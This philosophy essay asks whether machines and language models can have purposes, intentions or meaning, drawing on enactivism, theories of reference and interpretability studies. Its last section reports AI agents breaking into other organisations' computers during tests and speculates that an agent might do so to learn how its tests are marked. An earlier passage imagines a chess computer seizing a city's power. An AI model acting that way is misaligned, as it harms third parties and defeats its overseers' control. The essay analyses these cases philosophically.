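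In Alex O'Connor's interview *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, Seth gives one reason for connecting consciousness with life. Some neurons interact with metabolism, so a complete simulation of a brain would also have to simulate metabolism. Long also notes that sensations and emotions depend on chemicals that bind to receptors on cells. These facts complicate the stories of Otto and Henrietta, because a device that passed on only a neuron's electrical signals wouldn't do everything the neuron did. But they don't show that a device couldn't do the rest. To show that, Seth would need to argue that metabolism matters in itself, not just for its effects on how the brain works.

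Some commentators doubt that consciousness is limited to living things. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, thinks Seth's approach is indispensable for a balanced science of AI consciousness, but suggests that most of the properties Seth considers may not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence* points to hybrids of evolved and engineered material, and concludes that we are very unlikely to find convincing limits on what consciousness could be made of. Like Seth, Bishop and Nasuto think consciousness depends on processes grounded in metabolism, but they leave open the possibility of artificial consciousness.

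Seth's thesis is relevant to whether a machine could want anything only if wanting requires consciousness. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality would accept that it does, while Millikan would not. If they are right, being alive isn't enough for wanting, since an oak is alive but presumably isn't conscious. The oak would then have ends, as Aristotle thought, without wanting anything.

### Building something that can die

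Baker's mutating computer programs are one reason to expect the line between artefacts and natural objects to blur. In such "digital organisms", as The New Atlantis describes them, a chance change in a program's data may produce a working instruction. After many such changes, the program might be able to add any two numbers using a routine that nobody wrote. Such a routine can take thirty-five or more instructions in the right order.

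Baker (2009), in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, argues that artefacts really can malfunction, and that this is a fact about the things themselves, not just about our concepts. An artificial hip that seizes up is failing at what it is for. If she is right, there are real standards of success for artefacts as well as for hearts, though meeting them doesn't matter to the hip itself. *The Nature of Artifacts* (2003) questions the contrast between artefacts and natural things on other grounds, asking why the products of one natural species should count as outside nature. It also argues that an artefact always has more to it than its maker intended.

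These arguments count more against Fourie's sharp division than against Long or the enactivists. The rats with electrodes that Baker mentioned are alive, so Long can say they have wants, whatever engineers have done to them. Digital organisms copy themselves, but they don't make the memory or processor they run on. Researchers have simulated autopoietic systems since 1974, and Froese and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about whether a simulated system could really be autopoietic. If Searle's point about simulated rainstorms applies here, a simulated cell doesn't really keep itself alive.

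Since the early 1990s, chemists have been working on simple model cells that they can build in a laboratory. Varela wrote that if his account of living systems was correct, "they could be made at will". On his view, then, something could have a stake in its own existence even though a designer had made it.

Perhaps a thing can have purposes of its own without containing any cells. Suppose engineers send an automated factory to the moon. It mines and smelts ore, makes replacement parts for all its machinery, including the machinery that makes the parts, and repairs the wall that protects it from dust. It sends nothing back to Earth. If it stops for long, the cold ruins its batteries and it can never start again.

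This factory seems to satisfy both conditions for autopoiesis. If it counts as alive, then a machine can have whatever purposes living things have, and the view excludes only the machines that people have built so far. If it doesn't count as alive, defenders of the view have to say what a cell has that the factory lacks. They might point to the cell's chemistry, but Long admits that we don't yet know whether life must be based on carbon. And if nothing could matter to a factory, even one that maintains itself, as many people will suspect, then self-production can't be what makes things matter to a mouse either.

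### Prime numbers and cave paintings

A stake in survival may explain why sugar matters to a bacterium, but it doesn't easily explain how a woman can wonder whether there is a largest prime number. Her survival doesn't depend on the answer. She has to be alive to ask the question, but being alive doesn't make it a question about prime numbers rather than odd numbers.

Lavazza (2018), in *Human Beings and Robots*, raises a similar difficulty for biological theories such as Millikan's. These theories can explain fear of lions, but they have trouble explaining recent concepts, such as *ion*, or the thought that Raphael is a better portraitist than Pollock. Defenders usually say that such thoughts get their functions from their relations to more basic ones, but Lavazza objects that it is hard to spell out how.

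Enactivists could say that metabolism explains why people care about anything, while language and education explain what they can think about. This division is reasonable, but it limits what enactivists can conclude about machines. On this account, a machine without a metabolism might be unable to want anything and still have states about prime numbers.

Lavazza compares the purposes of humans and robots more generally. Builders program the purposes of today's robots, even those of a vacuum cleaner that finds its own way around a living room. A more advanced machine might choose new means to the end it was given. For example, a chess computer might take all of a city's electricity, including its hospitals', to power more memory and play better. But Lavazza thinks people can also have another kind of purpose, which he explains with a thought experiment from Jonas.

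Jonas imagines astronauts who land on an unknown planet and find cave drawings that resemble some of the local creatures. He thinks even crude drawings would show that whoever made them is like human beings, because a picture has no immediate practical use and its maker has deliberately kept some features of the animal and left out others. Lavazza grants that machines can already imitate an artist's style, but he thinks they can't yet act with a symbolic purpose of this kind, and he repeatedly includes the word "yet". He gives no exact test for such purposes and relies on our ability to recognise them.

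Lavazza's comparison fits poorly with the idea that purposes come from metabolism, since bacteria have a metabolism but don't draw. If human purposes are special because they go beyond survival, a stake in survival can't be what makes them special. Some hunger strikers even give up their lives for their purposes.

An enactivist can answer that the cave painter came to care about pictures only because she, or her ancestors, first cared about food. Caring may well have developed that way in human beings. But to exclude non-living machines, the enactivist would have to show that caring could not begin in any other way, and its origin in animals doesn't show that.

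## Do trained language models mean anything by what they write?

A language model has no metabolism and has never eaten, but it can write a page about hunger. Whether the word "hunger" on that page means anything is a separate question from whether anything matters to the model. If the word does mean something, its meaning might come from the model, its designers, its readers or the people whose writing it learned from.

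### What people write and what the model learns

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Engineers write its architecture, which is the arrangement of calculations that the text passes through. They also choose the training objective, which is the standard for adjusting the network. They don't write the weights, the numbers that determine how strongly one part of the network affects another. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has more than a hundred billion of these. They come from training, which goes roughly like this:

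1. A program splits a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each kind of token a number.
2. The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next.
3. The program checks which token actually comes next and changes the weights slightly to make that token more probable.
4. After a great many repetitions, engineers usually train the model further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes several replies to the same prompt, and people rank them by standards such as honesty and harmlessness. A second model learns to predict these rankings, and its scores serve as rewards for the first.

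Premise 1 of the origin argument, that designers cause a machine's apparent goals and meanings, is still true of language models in the sense that they wouldn't exist without designers. Premise 2, that these goals and meanings are derived from the designers' own, fits much less well. Nunes and Antunes give the example of Shakey, a robot of the early 1970s whose programmers carefully worked out how its symbols corresponded to things. Nobody did this for a language model. It may write correctly about a Welsh village that none of its engineers has heard of, in a language none of them reads. The meanings can't have come from the engineers, and the people who wrote about the village are a much more likely source.

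The syntax argument is less affected, because Searle's premises don't mention who wrote the rules, and a clerk could in principle still do the arithmetic of running a trained model without knowing what the numbers stand for. But people's talk about the world shaped the model's weights, and on some accounts of meaning, that history matters to whether the model means anything by what it writes.

### Ants in the sand

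*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2023) begins with a contrast based on an example of Putnam's. At a picnic, some ants happen to form the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Meanwhile Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same sentence. The ants' pattern doesn't say anything, but Luke's message says something false about the mathematician Peano, since Gödel proved the theorem. Luke's message is about Peano even though Luke has read only one short, mistaken article about him, and his only substantive belief about Peano is really true of Gödel.

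Luke can refer to Peano because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. This is an example of externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. Similarly, a man who can't tell elms from beeches still says something false if he points to an elm and calls it a beech.

Sceptics argue that a language model receives only strings of symbols, and that the form of a symbol can't determine what it refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that people have used these strings to refer to things, and that this history can determine what the words refer to even if the model has no access to it. They think the crucial question is whether the model belongs to a speech community, as Luke does. If belonging requires drawing the usual inferences from a word, a model should be able to do that, because it learns connections between words.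 If it requires an intention to use words as others do, that intention must be simple enough for a small child to have. They leave open whether a model could have it.

They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that responds to his brainwaves, which he gradually learns to use to exchange messages. Most people would say that his word "Peano" refers to Peano. This shows that isolation from the world doesn't by itself prevent reference. But one of Izzy's messages is "Get me out of here!", and we naturally assume he wants to get out, so the example is less helpful for deciding whether something with no wants could belong to a speech community.

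### Which bat does the model mean?

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models don't have those intentions.

Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying kind of bat, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everybody else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they think she is talking about that. Most of us would still judge that what she said is false. Her intention seems to settle which kind of bat she was talking about, even though her listeners have good reason to interpret her differently. Other sentences are ambiguous in more ways. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and the glasses could belong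 to either.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words, because any set of marks could have infinitely many interpretations. A speaker has to settle on one set of conventions, such as the British ones, under which a boot can be part of a car. Deferring to other speakers also takes an intention, as Kripke pointed out. If I hear the name "Napoleon" and decide to give it to my pet aardvark, I'm not using it to refer to the emperor.

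The examples show that a speaker's intentions can determine what she says, but not that whatever produces a meaningful inscription must have intentions. A photocopier has no intentions, but a photocopy of a letter about Napoleon is about Napoleon. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the letter's writer supplied the intention. This reply is harder to apply to language models, which often produce sentences that nobody has written before.

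### Libraries and new names

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, explain how a language model's sentences could get their meaning from human writers. They defend the psychologist Alison Gopnik's view that language models are a cultural technology, like libraries or printing presses, and call it bibliotechnism. On this view, a model has no beliefs, desires or intentions, so its words can have only derivative meaning, as the words on a photocopy do.

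A program that picks words at random from a library might by chance produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Lederman and Mahowald say that each word would keep its meaning, because the program copied it from somebody who meant something by it, but the string as a whole would mean nothing. If a program instead took somebody's sentence and replaced the name in it with another name from the library, it might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564". That sentence would be false but meaningful, even if nobody had ever thought it, because the program preserved the structure of the original.

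Grammar alone doesn't make words into a meaningful sentence, however. "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that a language model preserves intelligibility from its training text. It nearly always produces intelligible text, and it would presumably produce gibberish if engineers had trained it on gibberish. So its new sentences can inherit both the meanings of their words and whatever makes those words into a meaningful sentence.

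New names are a bigger problem for bibliotechnism. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them, and use it to state true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet criticising the French monarchy, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the reaction that ended the Terror. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but probably nobody had ever used it for him, so it can't have inherited its reference from the training data. They also describe, but don't carry out, a test in which a model would draw a new picture out of text characters, name its parts and then discuss them. These parts would not have existed until the model drew them.

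If the model has no intentions, somebody else's intentions must give "Marion Starlight" its reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider the people who gave feedback in training, the designers, the person who wrote the prompt, and the reader. Their objection to the prompt writer is that a random process might have produced the same prompt, and the name would still refer to Robespierre. This objection isn't very strong, because by their own account an accidental string of words isn't a meaningful sentence, and it is hard to be confident about what an answer to such a string would mean.

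They prefer an interpretationist explanation. Interpretationism is roughly the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. The simplest explanation of ChatGPT's answer is that it intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre, and this explanation also predicts how it would answer further questions about her. Anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true should therefore become somewhat more confident that language models have intentions. Searle would call these as-if intentions, like the thirst we attribute to a dry lawn.

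The case of Marion Starlight is also less clear than it looks. Perhaps the name refers to whoever fits the description, in which case it inherits its reference from older words such as "Committee of Public Safety". But other members of the Committee died in the same reaction. If the description fits two of them equally well, only something that guided the model as it wrote could make the name refer to one rather than the other. We would have to look inside the model to find out whether there was such a thing.

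### Designers and readers

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, an essay on nonsite.org, argues that a language model's sentences can be true or false because its designers meant it to produce true and relevant ones. The essay's writer, Samuel, shares an e-mail account with his son, who is also called Samuel, and both receive automatic messages from their bank. In each message, "Samuel" refers to only one of them, although nobody at the bank has either in mind. The general intentions of the programmers, the bank's employees and its customers are enough to make the name refer to him. Similarly, a thermostat that displays the correct temperature displays a truth because somebody designed it to do so.

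The essay rejects the philosopher Steffen Koch's view that a model inherits the reference of names from its training data, much as people pick up names from one another. Koch says the model's design plays the role that the intention to defer plays in people. The essay replies that training treats texts only as data about which words follow which, as if somebody were counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, and it cites ChatGPT's description of its own workings as support. But a photocopier responds only to patterns of ink, and its copies still keep the meaning of the original.

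Of these positions, this one comes closest to the origin argument. The designers' general intention might explain why the model's sentences can be true or false at all, but it can't explain why "Peano" refers to Peano rather than Gödel, since the designers may have heard of neither. The essay in effect grants this, because it says that an accidental duplicate of the model, never trained on anything people wrote, would not produce truths. Lederman and Mahowald also object that if one team built a model as a chatbot and another built the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, it would be odd if only the chatbot's text meant anything.

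Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, doubt that we should expect machines to get their meanings the way people do. In their example, an imaginary system called SmartCredit gives a woman called Lucie a credit score of 550, and her bank refuses her a mortgage because of it. Lucie wants to know what makes "550" an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the calculations, but she can't tell from them, because the same network might have learned to assess people's politics if its training data had been different. The programmers trained it on millions of old cases that human assessors had scored, adjusting it until its scores came close to the assessors' scores.

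Cappelen and Dever use this kind of external history to explain what the score means. They think existing versions of externalism are tied too closely to what human speakers do, and that we need a more abstract version before we can apply it to machines. They propose choosing the theory that would let people who interpret the system gain the most knowledge. Lederman and Mahowald think an approach based on readers is the most promising one for bibliotechnism. But it has to explain why wind-blown marks in the sand mean nothing, even though a reader would understand them just as well as the same words written by a person.

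This proposal would explain how Lucie's score can mean something without expressing what the designers had in mind. But if the score means something because of what its interpreters can learn from it, its meaning is still relative to them, so the score does not have intrinsic intentionality. This kind of meaning is enough for Lucie, who wants to know what the bank's score indicates about her.

### Looking inside

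Mandelkern and Linzen, like Lederman and Mahowald, mainly ask about the words a model produces. A model's internal states could be about things even if its words got their meaning from elsewhere, and researchers can test what those states do.

Earlier experiments compared the structure of these states with the structure of the world. *The Vector Grounding Problem* reports a comparison of 12 models trained only on text with 14 trained only on images. Fairly simple mappings could translate the internal patterns of one group into those of the other, and the match improved as the models got larger. This suggests that text alone contains much information about how things in the world resemble one another. But such a match doesn't show that a state is about anything, because, as with Putnam's rock, it is easy to find some mapping between two structures.

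An intervention can show more, because it tests whether the model uses the state. Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They used a second network to break the model's activity down into features, each of which tends to be active for one recognisable kind of thing. They found a group of features connected with Texas, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, between the features for Dallas and the answer. When they suppressed this group and activated the corresponding group for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They warn that their method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

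This is evidence against one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's reasons for denying that models have intentions. They contrast a model with Sita, who works out a route to New York University from her beliefs about the subway. They say a model has no memories of such places to consult, only information about how likely one token is to follow others. But Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have linked Dallas to Texas and then Texas to Austin. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that "bat" gets the same vector (the list of numbers that stands for a token inside the model) whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true only when the token enters the network. The transformer then changes each vector based on the surrounding words.

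On their own account, an ordinary speaker's intention to communicate need not be an explicit thought, and can be a connection between an internal representation and what she says. The Texas features are certainly connected with what the model says, so the remaining question is whether they *represent* Texas.

The experiment can't settle that. It does show that the features affect the answer whether or not anyone has labelled them, unlike the words on a page, which do nothing until somebody reads them. But the researchers chose the label "Texas", and a state that was only about the *word* "Texas" and which words usually go with it might respond to the intervention in the same way. Searle would say the researchers had found more symbols inside the machine. Someone who thinks all meaning comes from consciousness would want evidence that the model is conscious, which the experiment doesn't provide.

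### Does feedback connect a model with the world?

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière offer a way to distinguish an internal state about Texas from one about the word "Texas". They use a historical account of meaning like Millikan's and Dretske's, on which a state can be about something because of the function it acquired through learning. They grant that a model has no direct contact with most things it writes about. But most people have never been in contact with enriched uranium either, and can still think about it because they learned of it from others. Coelho Mollo and Millière see a model as another link in this chain of learning from others.

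This gives the model's states a causal connection with the world, but it doesn't explain how they could be wrong about it. If a model's only function is to predict the next token, it makes a mistake when it predicts the wrong token, even if the resulting sentence is true. If the text says that Shakespeare was born in 2023, "2023" is the right prediction. Coelho Mollo and Millière think human feedback changes this. When people reward a model for true answers and penalise false ones, it also acquires the function of saying what is true. If it then says that Shakespeare was born in 2023, it has failed by a standard that depends on the world.

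They don't infer from this that the model understands anything or has a mind. They also conclude that adding pictures isn't enough to connect a model with the world, because a model that only learns which captions go with which images may still not have the function of representing the world correctly.

Raters reward what they *believe* to be true, so if they share a mistake, training will reward the model for repeating it. Perhaps the model's function is therefore only to say what its raters will approve of. The same doubt arose about Dretske's jay and the harmless mimics. But developers also train models on tasks where success doesn't depend on anyone's approval, such as writing a program that has to pass certain tests. The case that a model has states about what programs do is therefore stronger than the case that it has states about Shakespeare.

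Lederman and Mahowald object that models without such feedback also seem to produce meaningful text. But the two positions are compatible, because the text could have derivative meaning, as a photocopy does, even if the model's internal states had no meaning of their own until feedback gave them the right sort of function.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises a different doubt, that models might be just as successful without being connected with the world in this way. If so, their success isn't evidence of the connection. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't need that evidence, since their argument concerns how a model acquired its states. But their conclusion is then only as secure as the historical account, which also implies that Swampman has no thoughts.

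Neither side of this dispute gives the origin argument much support. On the historical account, the rewards people choose help a model to have meanings of its own. If instead only conscious beings can mean anything, it doesn't matter who chose the rewards.

### Is sampling choosing?

A model might have states about Texas without meaning anything by the sentences it writes, since to mean something by a sentence is to intend something. Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor actions of their own.

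1. Only an agent that can commit itself to what it does is morally responsible.
2. Such an agent must have intrinsic intentionality and be able to take its actions as its own.
3. An agent of this kind has free will in the sense that responsibility requires.
4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to take their actions as their own.
5. So they are not morally responsible.

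Premise 4 is the one that concerns meaning. Keshet supports it partly by describing how a model produces each token. It gives every possible token a score, turns the scores into probabilities, and usually picks a token at random according to those probabilities:

probability of a token = e^(its score ÷ T) ÷ the sum of e^(score ÷ T) over all tokens

T is the temperature, a setting that the people running the model can change. If the only candidates are "mat" with a score of 2 and "rug" with a score of 1, the model picks "mat" about 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 88 per cent at 0.5. Keshet points out that this variation isn't choosing, because a random event isn't something one has decided on.

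That is right, but the model may still be choosing in some other way. People can also set a model to always take the highest-scoring token, which removes chance. If the model makes any choices, they must lie in what determines the scores, such as the states that made "Austin" probable. Similarly, if a woman tosses a coin to choose between two equally good restaurants, her wish for dinner is still her own.

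Keshet's account of training is also too narrow. He says that models learn to predict the next token of human text and that sampling plays no part in their training. This is true of the first stage, but in reinforcement learning the model samples whole replies, and the rewards for those replies change its weights. To defend his claim that training doesn't involve truth conditions, Keshet therefore needs to answer Coelho Mollo and Millière. Otherwise his case against intrinsic intentionality is no stronger than the arguments it mainly rests on, which are Searle's argument about syntax and the argument from symbol grounding.

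His argument about taking actions as one's own is more independent. He says models lack a unified perspective from which to endorse or disown what they produce. They may write in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and defend breaking them in another, without treating either claim as binding.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a Claude model's reply as if the model had written it, then asked whether it had meant to say this. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. But if he also added the internal pattern for "bread" at an earlier point, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it. So its answer seems to depend partly on a check of its earlier states, not just on how odd the word looks.

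In another test, Lindsey planted the pattern for a concept and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best, but even at the best settings Opus 4.1 detected the pattern and named the concept only about 20 per cent of the time.

These results count against the claim that a model has no way to distinguish what it produced from what someone else inserted. But they are far from showing that the model commits itself to what it says. A person who makes a promise usually still feels bound by it a week later, whereas the model's check concerned a word in the same conversation. The model also invented reasons for a planted word, which shows how easily it can be wrong about itself, although people invent reasons for their own behaviour too. Keshet may well be right that current models don't commit themselves to what they say, but if so, the reason isn't that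 someone designed them.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

Companies now use language models to run agents, programs that carry out long tasks by operating other software. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that, without their developers' authorisation, some of their agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

Such incidents count against the idea that a machine extends its designers' will, if that means the designers control what it does. The developers wanted the agents to stay within limits and could switch them off, but still didn't prevent the break-ins. Wiener's worry about machines that act before their makers understand what is happening applies much better to these agents than to Samuel's checkers program.

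The incidents don't settle whether the developers are the source of the agents' purposes. Suppose developers reward an agent for passing tests, and it breaks into a computer to find out how somebody will mark its next test. They would have forbidden this if they had foreseen it, but it may still serve the end they rewarded. Samuel could call the break-in a subsidiary intention. Or training may have given the agent an end that the developers never wanted, as with the careless engineer's cleaning robot. They would then have caused the agent's end without sharing it. Either way, the break-in doesn't show that the agent wants anything. A lorry whose brakes have failed is also out of its driver's control. Unlike the lorry, the agent selects means that suit an end, but a chess program does that too.
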